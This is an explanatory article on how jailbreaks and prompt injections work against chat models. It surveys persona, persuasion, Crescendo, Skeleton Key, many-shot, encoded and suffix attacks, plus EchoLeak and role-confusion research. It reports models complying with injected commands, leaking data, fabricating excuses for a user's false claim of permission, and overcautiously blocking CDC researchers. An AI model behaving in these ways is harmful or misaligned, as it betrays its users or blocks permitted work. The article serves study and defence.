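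Shen and colleagues found that OpenAI's November 2023 update to GPT-3.5 stopped most of the 55 prompts from working, but that small changes of wording could make some of them work again. Earlier fixes for DAN had the same weakness. Each one blocked a particular prompt, but users could still write new ones based on the same idea.

### Two reasons why safety training fails

The most widely used explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two causes, called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

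A chat model has competing objectives because developers train it to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. These objectives rarely conflict, since most requests are harmless. A jailbreak of this kind frames a harmful request so that refusing would conflict with one of the other objectives. For example, some jailbreaks include a harmless instruction about the form of the reply. Developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to follow it, and once the reply has begun cooperatively, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation. In such a case, the training on the other objectives outweighs the safety training, which is still present.

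Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model can understand a request in a form that its safety training didn't cover. A model learns its abilities from an enormous body of text, including obscure languages, computer formats and codes, but its safety training uses far fewer examples. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of jailbreaking, gives the example of Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A model that has learned to read Base64 can understand an encoded request, even though it doesn't look like the requests the model learned to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes the mismatch to safety training that fits too closely to the patterns in its limited data.

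A more capable model can therefore be easier to attack in some ways. Wei and colleagues found that some encoded requests worked on GPT-4 but failed on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo because it could not read them. They argued that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself and that safety mechanisms had to be as sophisticated as the model they protected. They used the two causes to design attacks that succeeded on every request in a set drawn from the companies' own safety tests.

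Neither cause requires the model to have learned something false. A model that explains something dangerous after a jailbreak may have learned the subject correctly, and the failure is that it answered at all. When a model invents a refund rule, it is responding to a legitimate question for which it has no true answer.

The two causes are a less certain explanation for jailbreaks than their repetition in many papers suggests. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them "a prominent hypothesis" and says the specific reasons for failure are not well enough understood. Researchers can usually assign a successful jailbreak to one cause or the other afterwards, but predicting which wording will succeed is much harder. One result from Wei and colleagues does support the idea of uneven coverage. Role-play jailbreaks failed completely against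 Anthropic's Claude v1.3, apparently because Anthropic had trained the model against them, while other kinds still worked.

### Techniques that exploit helpfulness

Persona and fiction prompts are the oldest family of jailbreaks. Writing a villain's dialogue is a legitimate task for a chatbot, and a model that always refused would be useless to novelists. A persona jailbreak exploits this willingness by having a character say something the model would otherwise refuse to write. The visitor who got a cruel poem about a lifeguard by calling it part of a story used the same method. Training can counter known characters, as Claude v1.3 showed, but users can always invent new ones.

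Some jailbreaks use persuasion instead of asking the chatbot to play a character. In January 2024, Yi Zeng and colleagues published *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, which listed 40 persuasion techniques that social scientists had studied in people, such as appeals to evidence or authority. The researchers trained a model to rewrite forbidden requests using these techniques. Within ten tries, the rewritten requests had an attack success rate above 92% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, but Anthropic's Claude models resisted them. The researchers told OpenAI and Meta before publishing and warned that the examples in the paper might soon stop working.

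Mark Russinovich, Ahmed Salem and Ronen Eldan of Microsoft described the Crescendo technique in April 2024. The conversation starts with a harmless subject and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps, each of which builds on the model's previous reply. No single message has to look alarming, and by the end the model is continuing a text that it largely wrote itself. The researchers got the technique to work on models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, usually in fewer than ten turns. An automated version beat earlier techniques by 29 to 61 percentage points on GPT-4 and by 49 to 71 on Gemini Pro. Microsoft informed the other companies and changed its own filters to examine the pattern of a whole conversation, since a filter that checks one message at a time can't detect an escalation.

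Skeleton Key, which Russinovich published for Microsoft in June 2024, tries to get the model to amend its safety guidelines so that it adds a warning to an answer instead of refusing. If this works, the model appears to follow a safety policy while complying with everything. This makes Skeleton Key a universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour rather than one specific behaviour, as a narrow jailbreak does. In tests in April and May 2024, seven models from six companies complied in every category of harm that Microsoft tried, while GPT-4 mostly resisted. Microsoft shared the finding with the other developers, updated its own products, and advised operators to filter both requests and answers.

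Skeleton Key also resembles prompt injection, because the user disguises text as a change of policy, much as Colin Fraser posed as a manager at the car dealership. But it overrides the model maker's rules, so "jailbreak" is the better name.

### Techniques that leave familiar ground

Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic published in April 2024, fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, so that the model will do the same. It exploits in-context learning, the ability of chat models to pick up a pattern from examples in their prompt, such as a style from a few sample translations. Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic found that a handful of examples had little effect, but that with up to 256 of them, the attack worked on models from several companies. Its effectiveness grew with the number of examples according to a power law, a pattern also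 seen in harmless in-context learning.

The attack had only recently become possible. At the start of 2023, a typical model could take in about as much text as a long essay. A year later, some could take in several novels. Anthropic told other developers about the problem in advance. Further safety training only raised the number of examples an attacker needed. Checking and altering prompts before they reached the model worked better, cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one test.

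Unusual languages exploit the gap in coverage most directly. Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach of Brown University reported in October 2023 that GPT-4 refused almost all of a set of 520 harmful requests in English but complied with 79% of them in languages that have little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The 79% counts a request as a success if any of several languages worked. The best single language, Zulu, managed 53%. The researchers informed OpenAI. They also pointed out that speakers of these languages have weaker protection every day, whether or not anyone is attacking. (Whether such answers were accurate enough to be of use to anyone is another matter, and some tests of jailbreaks got it wrong.)

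A machine-searched suffix is a string of characters that a program generates and adds to the end of a harmful request. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, published a method for finding such suffixes called GCG, for "greedy coordinate gradient". It repeatedly alters the suffix, keeping the changes that make a cooperative reply more likely. The result usually looks like gibberish. It exploits both of the causes Wei and colleagues described, since the text resembles nothing in safety training and the search favors suffixes that make the reply start agreeably.

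The search needs access to a model's internal numbers, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep secret for their main models. Zou and colleagues ran it on small open models and found that the suffixes also worked on the closed ones. They reported success rates of more than 80% on GPT-3.5 and 66% on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. The researchers warned the companies, which blocked the suffixes in the paper but had no general defence, and the program could always produce more. This kind of transfer is still a concern. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, from September 2026, describes jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems".

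The success rates from 2023 and 2024 are out of date, since all of the models behind them have successors, but the techniques have lasted longer. Developers have come to rely less on the model's own refusals and more on safety classifiers around it, as Microsoft and Anthropic had begun to do in response to Crescendo and many-shot jailbreaking.

### Does persuasion still work?

Newer chat models often "reason", meaning that they write out working before they reply, which might help them notice manipulation. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at the Wharton School in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They used the seven principles of persuasion that one of them, the psychologist Robert Cialdini, had popularised: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (the sense that others are doing it) and unity (a shared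 identity).

Every request was for help making a regulated substance. For each principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that applied it and a control of similar length and tone that did not. They tested both versions with six substances on three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, running 500 conversations for each combination, or 126,000 in total. A language model rated each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two people. The scale measured how much detail a reply contained, not whether the chemistry was right.

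Average compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones. Persuasion raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. In an earlier study of GPT-4o mini, a smaller model without reasoning, persuasion had raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%, though part of that study used an easier task, getting the model to insult the user. Reasoning therefore seems to reduce the effect of persuasion but not eliminate it. In some conversations, a model's reasoning even included a remark that the user was trying flattery.

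The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The study tested each principle with only one pair of wordings, and repeating that pair thousands of times can't show what a different pair would have done. Compliance with the control prompts alone ranged from 19% to 57%, a spread more than twice as wide as the average effect of persuasion. Commitment had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%, but in that condition the model had already answered a related, easier request, so the test resembled a two-step Crescendo. Leaving commitment out reduces the average gain from 16 percentage points to about 12. The researchers warn against using the results to rank the principles.

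The overall rates also don't measure how often these models help people make drugs. The researchers picked substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, because persuasion can't make a visible difference when the models always do one or the other.

Meincke and colleagues suggest that the models learned the effect from human writing, in which people defer to experts and stand by their commitments, and that human feedback then rewarded polite, cooperative replies. This explanation is close to the idea of competing objectives. Their data don't fully support their conclusion that the vulnerability is "sociological, not technical", because a model's response to social cues is also a product of its training, which developers can presumably change. More practically, they found that an attacker needs no special expertise to make a model more likely to comply.

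### Conversations of several turns

Cisco, a maker of networking and security products, tested how chatbots respond when an attacker keeps going after the first reply. In July 2026, The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers had got information about biological weapons out of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The article gave attack success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models.

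Those percentages match a report that Cisco had released in May. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) covered subjects including hate speech, profanity and attempts to extract a system prompt, as well as biological weapons. The 88% is one model's rate across all the subjects. A reader of the headline could easily think that 88% of questions about bioweapons had succeeded, which the report does not show.

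Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in all. They also ran 1,456 conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the replies, and these contained 6,986 attacks. Seven of the 15 models show how differently the two tests could turn out:

| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
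| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

GPT-5.4 looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts but failed more than twice as often in conversation. Turning on reasoning halved the failure rate of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, a larger difference than many of those between rival companies' models. Single-prompt scores could badly mislead anyone choosing a model, and Conley and Chang note that several of the most widely used safety tests report only those scores.

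By contrast, Amazon's Nova models did much better in conversation. A likelier explanation than the extra turns is that the two tests used different attacks, since more turns give an attacker more chances and are unlikely to make a model safer. The gap between the columns would then reflect the content of the attacks as well as the number of turns. Conley and Chang say that their comparison is not causal and that they chose some of the prompts because they were known to work well.

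There were about 4.8 attacks per conversation, which suggests that an "attack" is a single attempt within a conversation. If so, the share of conversations in which the attacker succeeded at least once could be higher than the percentages in the table.

The report also compares five strategies that run over several turns. More than three years after DAN, role-play had the highest success rate, at 29.9%, and Crescendo had the lowest, at 20.0%. The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy, since the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart within each strategy.

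Cisco has a commercial interest in these results. Amy Chang, who co-wrote the report, also co-wrote *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026), a post promoting a Cisco product that tests companies' AI systems for weaknesses. The report recommends that buyers get more testing of this kind. However, it also discloses that the models were tested without the system prompts and filters that would surround them in a finished product, so a chatbot built on one of them might resist attacks better.

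### How much effort a jailbreak takes now

Tests of more recent models concentrate on the most dangerous subjects, where developers have put their strongest safeguards. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measured how much it costs an attacker to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported in July that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

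Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 it was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates are low, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 50% after about 12 attempts on the first model and about 50 on the second. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may ban the account long before the fiftieth. In 2025, OpenAI banned users who asked about poisons and biological weapons.

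Stricter refusals can also block legitimate work. The Next Web's article also mentions that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working on a hantavirus outbreak. They had a good reason to ask about a pathogen, but someone planning harm could have worded the request the same way.

### What real attackers typed

In August 2026, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Cisco Talos, published evidence of what criminals actually do, adding to laboratory evidence of what can work. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep logs of users' prompts, and some hackers had accidentally exposed theirs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Talos collected and read the logs.

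Talos found none of the elaborate techniques, such as sophisticated encodings. In most cases the attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied. Many said they owned the equipment they wanted to attack. Others described the work as a hacking contest or a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. Some divided a job into pieces that looked harmless on their own, or described it in neutral terms. After a model refused its requests, one attacker switched to an open model with its safeguards removed, which made a jailbreak unnecessary.

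One man was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model at first objected that the recipients had never signed up for his service and that the messages came close to phishing (tricking people with fake messages). He replied that the addresses belonged to his own former users. The model accepted this and withdrew its ethical objection. It also suggested that the lists bore other companies' names because somebody on his team must have labelled them that way, although the man had not said so and the lists contradicted it.

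The model fabricated its explanation during a jailbreak. Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation don't require the model to get any fact wrong, but a false claim of permission works by giving it false information. Training on facts could not have exposed the man's lie, because it was about himself and his data. The model then added a falsehood to make the lie fit the evidence. Checking the model's statements against the files might have caught that falsehood, and perhaps the man's lie as well.

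Refusals sometimes came too late. Another attacker claimed to be testing the defences of a home network and got a model to write software for flooding websites with traffic. The model had already produced a basic working version when it emerged that the attacker controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, and only then did it begin to object. The attacker knew little about programming and spent much of the rest of the conversation trying to get the model to fix faults, while more skilled attackers got much more out of the same kinds of tools.

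The logs can't be used to calculate an attack success rate comparable with Cisco's other figures. They come from people careless enough to leave them exposed, and more careful attackers may use subtler methods or other models. Talos belongs to a company that sells defences, and it urges organisations to adopt AI agents of their own. Still, the logs give reason to doubt that stopping the named techniques would stop most misuse. A criminal may type exactly the same sentence as a security tester who has permission to attack a network. The model can't tell them apart from the sentence alone, so whoever runs the service would have to verify permission in some other way, for example by checking who owns the network.

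## Instructions hidden in emails and web pages

The hackers in Talos's logs typed their own requests. In an indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The user asks the model for something ordinary, such as a summary of the morning's emails, and one of those emails contains an attacker's instructions to the model.

### How a stranger's text reaches the model

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". Companies were connecting chat models to search engines, inboxes and other software, and Greshake and colleagues pointed out that anyone able to put text in front of such a model could try to give it instructions. Researchers had mostly assumed until then that the attacker was the person using the chatbot. Greshake and colleagues compared the new risk to a computer running a program from an unknown source.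 A chat model takes its instructions in ordinary language, so any text it retrieves might work as a program.

An attacker can put instructions where a model is likely to find them, such as on a web page that ranks high in search results or in code that programmers copy into their own projects. An attacker can also email them to someone whose assistant reads the inbox. Sometimes users bring the instructions in themselves by pasting a passage from a website into a chatbot. The instructions can work even when people can't see them. Microsoft's Edge browser had a sidebar in which Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open, and researchers found that invisible instructions on the page still affected the model.

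The damage depends on what the chatbot can do. A model that reads and sends email could pass on private data, or forward the injected text to other people's assistants, much as a computer worm spreads. A model that only answers questions could still recommend a scam website or give a distorted summary. In the Bing Chat tests, the model sometimes ran further searches for evidence to support a claim the attacker had planted, or misreported the results.

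An operator who connects a chatbot to more sources to reduce hallucination therefore also gives attackers more places to put their text.

Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks were possible on the models of early 2023 but did not measure how often they succeeded. Two years later, other researchers found a way to use such an attack against a product that thousands of companies had adopted.

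### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software, answers an employee's questions using the emails and files that the employee can access. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could use Copilot to steal some of that material by sending a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from Aim Labs' report.

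The employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary work question, such as one about a project, and did not have to click on anything. When Copilot searched for relevant material, it retrieved the outsider's email along with the company's own documents, and the model followed the instructions in the email. It put sensitive details from the documents into a web address in its answer. The program displaying the answer then contacted that address automatically, as if to load a picture, which sent the details to the attacker.

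The attacker had no account at the company, so they could not ask Copilot anything directly. But Copilot could read the employee's emails and any file the employee could open, and anything it retrieved to answer the question could have leaked.

Microsoft had installed several defences. A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming text, a filter removed links to outside websites from answers, and a further restriction limited which sites the display could contact. Aim Labs found a gap in each and reported the problem privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and both organisations made it public on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The product was in real use, but the only known attack was Aim Labs' own demonstration.

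If the employee had asked when a project was due, Copilot could have given the right date while sending the stolen details out in the web address. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken picture. Every sentence in the answer could have been true, so someone checking it against the company's files would have found no error. The stolen details were valuable because they were accurate. The attack also did not require the model to write anything that safety training teaches it to refuse.

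### Judging the speaker by style

Developers use role labels to mark web page text as coming from a tool, and they train models not to follow instructions from tools. Models sometimes follow them anyway. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that this happens because a model judges who is speaking mostly by how the text sounds, and much less by its label. A model can then treat a command on a web page as if it came from the user because it reads like something a user would type.

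A model might resist an injected command in two ways. It might keep track of which text came from a web page and ignore any command in it, however worded. Or it might have learned from training that certain requests, such as one to send a file of passwords to a stranger, are usually attacks. Only keeping track of the source would also protect against new attacks.

To find out which of these models do, the researchers examined their hidden states. A hidden state is the long list of numbers a model uses to represent a token it reads. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from those numbers the role that the model had assigned to the token. In ordinary conversations, text with a user label nearly always sounds like a user too, so a probe trained on them could have learned either cue. The researchers instead took 250 passages of web text for each model and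 put every passage under each of five labels: system, user, tool, assistant, and the model's private reasoning. Because the words were the same under all five labels, the probe could learn only the label's effect on the hidden state.

For each token, the probe gives a probability for each role. The researchers call the probability of the user role "Userness":

Userness of a token = P(user | the token's hidden state)

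"Toolness" and "Systemness" work the same way. "CoTness" is the probability that the token belongs to the model's chain of thought, or written reasoning.

The researchers tried the probe on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning had an average CoTness of 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation under a user label. In that last case, the reasoning had an average Userness of only 2%. Although the probe had learned only from labels, it responded to style. This suggests that the model represents "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way.

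The researchers then took 200 real conversations and relabelled them as the output of a tool. This resembles an injection, in which words that sound like a user's arrive from a web page. The table gives the results for the users' messages:

| Model | Userness, correct label | Userness, labelled as tool output | Toolness, labelled as tool output |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
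| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The label had some effect, but style had far more. If the label alone had decided the role, Userness would have dropped to about zero and Toolness would have risen to nearly 100%.

### How well the probes predicted success

These readings matter for security only if they are related to what a model does next. To test this, the researchers had another model write text that imitated the target model's private reasoning, then put that text in a user's message or on a web page.

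For the user's message, they used StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, and six OpenAI models from 2025. Without the imitation, the models complied with 0–4% of the requests. With it, the attack success rate averaged 60%. The rate was above 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models. For three Chinese models, it was 74% to 92%. A language model judged whether each reply supplied the requested information, but not whether that information was correct.

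In the web page test, an agent (a chat model that carries out tasks by using tools) had to summarise a page that also contained an injected command to send a private file to an outside server. Across 100 pages, the command alone worked 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and 0–2% on the other models. With the imitation reasoning added, it worked 56–70% of the time.

The argument in the imitation text apparently made little difference, because absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). Style mattered much more. In the result that Willison quoted, success on StrongREJECT fell from 61% to 10% when a model reworded the text to keep the argument but remove the style of the target's reasoning. The paper's main text treats these figures as averages and reports a similarly large fall in all six models. A table in the appendix gives the same two figures for gpt-oss-20b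 alone, but attacks on that model succeeded over 80% of the time in the main test, so the table may be mislabelled.

The researchers compared the probe's readings with the outcomes for gpt-oss-20b only. Across 626 attempts on StrongREJECT (the 313 imitations and their reworded versions), the success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest. Rewording lowered both CoTness and success, which explains some of this trend.

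An experiment with web pages gives stronger evidence because the injected command was identical in all 1,000 attempts. Only the surrounding text changed. It came from 212 templates, some of which presented the command as coming from the user. The command succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Userness also predicted success among templates that claimed the same role. In the researchers' regression, an extra 10 percentage points of Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. The probe measures Userness before the model starts its reply, so the researchers suggest that a similar probe might one day serve as a warning system, but they did not test this.

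Position matters as well as style. In gpt-oss-20b, text at the very start of the input had a Systemness close to 100% even without a label, while a correctly labelled system prompt that began 100 tokens later had about 5%. This could help explain why customers can sometimes override an operator's instructions, as Bakke did at the car dealership. In 160 tests where the user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, the researchers used the probe's readings to predict which one the model would follow. Given one case of each outcome, their method would correctly identify which was which 74% of the time, compared with 59% for a prediction based on text length.

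### What role confusion explains

Role confusion can explain both jailbreaks and prompt injections. When the imitation text was in a user's message, the user was the attacker and was trying to get past the model's safety training, so this was a jailbreak. When the text was on a web page, the attacker was a third party and the user lost a private file, so this was an indirect injection. In both cases, the model gave the text more authority than its label warranted.

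But many jailbreaks don't imitate a more trusted role, and Ye and colleagues leave those out of their claim. A harmful request in Zulu still sounds like a user, and the uneven coverage of safety training across languages better explains why GPT-4 will answer it. Role confusion seems to fit many-shot jailbreaking better, because the prompt includes invented replies from an assistant. The researchers suggest that confusion may build up over a long stretch of imitation, but they did not test this. Role confusion doesn't explain hallucination. The chatbot made up an answer about the pool's Easter opening hours even though the visitor who asked was a user and sounded like one.

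The theory has more trouble explaining the attacks that failed. In gpt-oss-120b, users' words kept 85% Userness under a tool label, yet the model obeyed plain injected commands at most 2% of the time. If the model mistook such commands for a user's, it should presumably have obeyed them more often. Ye and colleagues answer that training has taught models to recognise this familiar kind of attack. That is plausible, but the label might also affect the model in a way the probe does not detect.

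The evidence that confusion causes the failures is also indirect. When the researchers changed the text, both the probe's reading and the model's behaviour changed. It would be more convincing to alter the hidden states directly, without changing the text, and see whether the behaviour still changed. They also ran their probes only on open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models may distinguish between speakers more reliably.

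### Why good scores can mislead

A model that has learned to recognise known attacks will do well on a test made up of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences against jailbreaks and injections by adapting their attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

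Fixed benchmarks use the same list of attacks every time, so a defence passes if it stops those attacks. A real attacker who fails can change the wording and try again. Nasr and colleagues imitated this with programs that generated an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

Two of the defences add something to the prompt. "Spotlighting" uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and "prompt sandwiching" repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, had a success rate as low as 1%. The automated search raised the rate to over 95% for both defences, and the human participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. Repeating the user's request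 gave little protection when the injected task looked like a necessary part of that request.

The 95% is the success rate a persistent attacker eventually reaches, not the chance that a single malicious email will work. The attackers in the tests had plenty of computing power and, in some of the tests, full access to the model's internal numbers. The researchers tested whether someone could break each defence, not what resources that would take. They also tested the defences one at a time, whereas a company can combine several. Still, attackers can often practise on their own copy of a commercial product before targeting a victim, and Aim Labs got past several of Microsoft's defences in a row.

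Practising on the victim's own system is riskier for an attacker, because failed attempts leave traces. David C recommends that operators log the model's inputs, outputs and calls to other software. A run of failed calls may reveal an attacker who is still working out what to write.

### Training and filters

Developers train models to rank instructions by their source, which is called the instruction hierarchy. The operator's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat web pages and tool results as information rather than instructions. A model that did this perfectly could safely summarise a hostile email. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including two that train models to resist prompt injection, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, and found that neither was robust against adaptive attacks.

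One response is to make the training adaptive too. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company did this for Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT can click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack the browser agent. The attacking model drafts an injection and runs it in a simulator, which shows how the agent would react, including the reasoning that OpenAI hides from outsiders. The attacking model can then revise the draft several times before finalizing it. OpenAI trains the agent to ignore the attacks that succeed.

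In one attack found this way, a malicious email in the user's inbox contained an instruction to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

OpenAI has an advantage over outsiders here because it can see the agent's reasoning and can afford to run far more trials than most of them. But the method can only fix weaknesses that the attacking model finds. OpenAI's post also does not give success rates from before and after the training, so it is hard to know how much the agent improved.

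Ye and colleagues see another drawback in training models to recognise attacks. A model trained to treat uploads of private files as suspicious may do so even when its user wants to upload one. The model then decides which requests are acceptable, including requests that users have every right to make. If the model could reliably distinguish a user's request from a web page's, it would not need to treat both as suspicious.

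Filters outside the model are useful against crude attacks, but an injected instruction can be hard to tell from ordinary correspondence. A request for weapon recipes is suspicious wherever it appears, whereas many office emails contain instructions such as "please send me the figures by Friday". A filter strict enough to remove every instruction would remove much of what the user wanted summarised. In EchoLeak, the attacker's email was worded like an ordinary request to its human recipient, and Microsoft's classifier let it through.

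### Limits on what the chatbot can do

David C would put more effort into limiting the damage than into keeping hostile text out. He advises operators to assume that an attacker who controls the text can use any tool the model can use, and to restrict those tools with ordinary software whose rules the text cannot change. He cites a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the swimming pool has no right to issue refunds, so a model reading the stranger's email should not be able to issue them either.

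This principle would have stopped EchoLeak. Copilot would have lost access to the company's files once it began to process the stranger's email, because the stranger had no right to read them. The principle would also prevent some useful work, such as answering a supplier's question by looking something up in an internal document. Reddy and Gujral recommend something similar, strictly separating outside emails from internal documents, and admit that Copilot might then miss relevant information.

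Users can impose some limits themselves. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need and to give it specific tasks. A broad instruction, such as to read the inbox and do whatever is necessary, makes it easier for instructions hidden in an email to redirect the agent. The agent is also supposed to ask for confirmation before it sends an email or buys something, which helps only if the user reads the request carefully.

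### Whether anyone can solve it

David C, writing for the National Cyber Security Centre on 8 December 2025, warned that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. Two weeks later OpenAI called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams, which people keep adapting. OpenAI expects attackers to keep finding new methods, while David C blames the lack of separation between instructions and data.

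David C's argument shows why there is no guarantee, but it doesn't rule out a much more reliable model. A next-token predictor could in principle learn to track where every piece of text came from. Ye and colleagues treat this as an open research problem and hope that different designs or training methods will make models represent a text's source separately from its style. For now, operators have to plan for the possibility that an injection will succeed.

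### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI applied this reasoning in Lockdown Mode, a security setting for ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting in February for business and institutional customers, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode turns off or limits features that an attacker could use to send data out of a conversation, including live web browsing, pictures in answers, file downloads and agent mode. Injected text cannot turn a disabled feature back on. ChatGPT can still read web pages, but only from copies that OpenAI has already stored, so reading one does not send a request to an outside server.

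Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode. He uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for a system that can access private data, reads untrusted text and can send information out. Copilot met all three conditions in the EchoLeak case. Lockdown Mode mainly restricts the system's ability to send information out, so the user's data should not leak even if the model follows an attacker's instructions.

The model may still follow injected instructions, though. On a help page that Willison quotes, OpenAI warns that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file could still affect "the behavior or accuracy of a response". A user in Lockdown Mode could therefore receive a false summary that an attacker dictated, and it would look like a hallucination. OpenAI also does not promise that nothing will leak. In a statement that appears in The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*,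 the company said that risk could remain through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features, or new techniques.

OpenAI describes Lockdown Mode as unnecessary for most users. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more*, OpenAI writes in its FAQ that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk" but could become more harmful as attackers improve. Six months earlier, OpenAI had called it one of the most significant risks it defends against in Atlas. Both statements can be true if few attacks succeed today, but a user deciding whether to connect a bank account to ChatGPT could reasonably find them confusing.

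Researchers at the security company Check Point later found a way around Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can preview a web page when a conversation contains the page's code, and the preview could open a pop-up window that Lockdown Mode didn't restrict. An attacker could have used this to steal the contents of a chat, and in the desktop version the user wouldn't have had to click anything. The attack could have started from a malicious prompt, a shared conversation or a customised version of ChatGPT made by the attacker. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, before The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) made the details widely known on 5 November.

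A week before that article, another company, Parameter Labs, described a separate flaw in the same preview feature. A user who opened an attacker's shared conversation and clicked the preview could have lost control of their account. Both flaws were in the software around the model, where programmers can usually fix a mistake completely once they know about it.

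## Cases that are hard to sort: a leaked system prompt, planted falsehoods and invented software packages

To sort a bad answer, someone has to know whether it is false, whether anyone caused it on purpose and whose rule it broke. Outsiders often lack that information. In February 2023, users of a new Microsoft chatbot obtained a text they couldn't classify because they had no way to check whether it was real.

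### Bing's secret instructions

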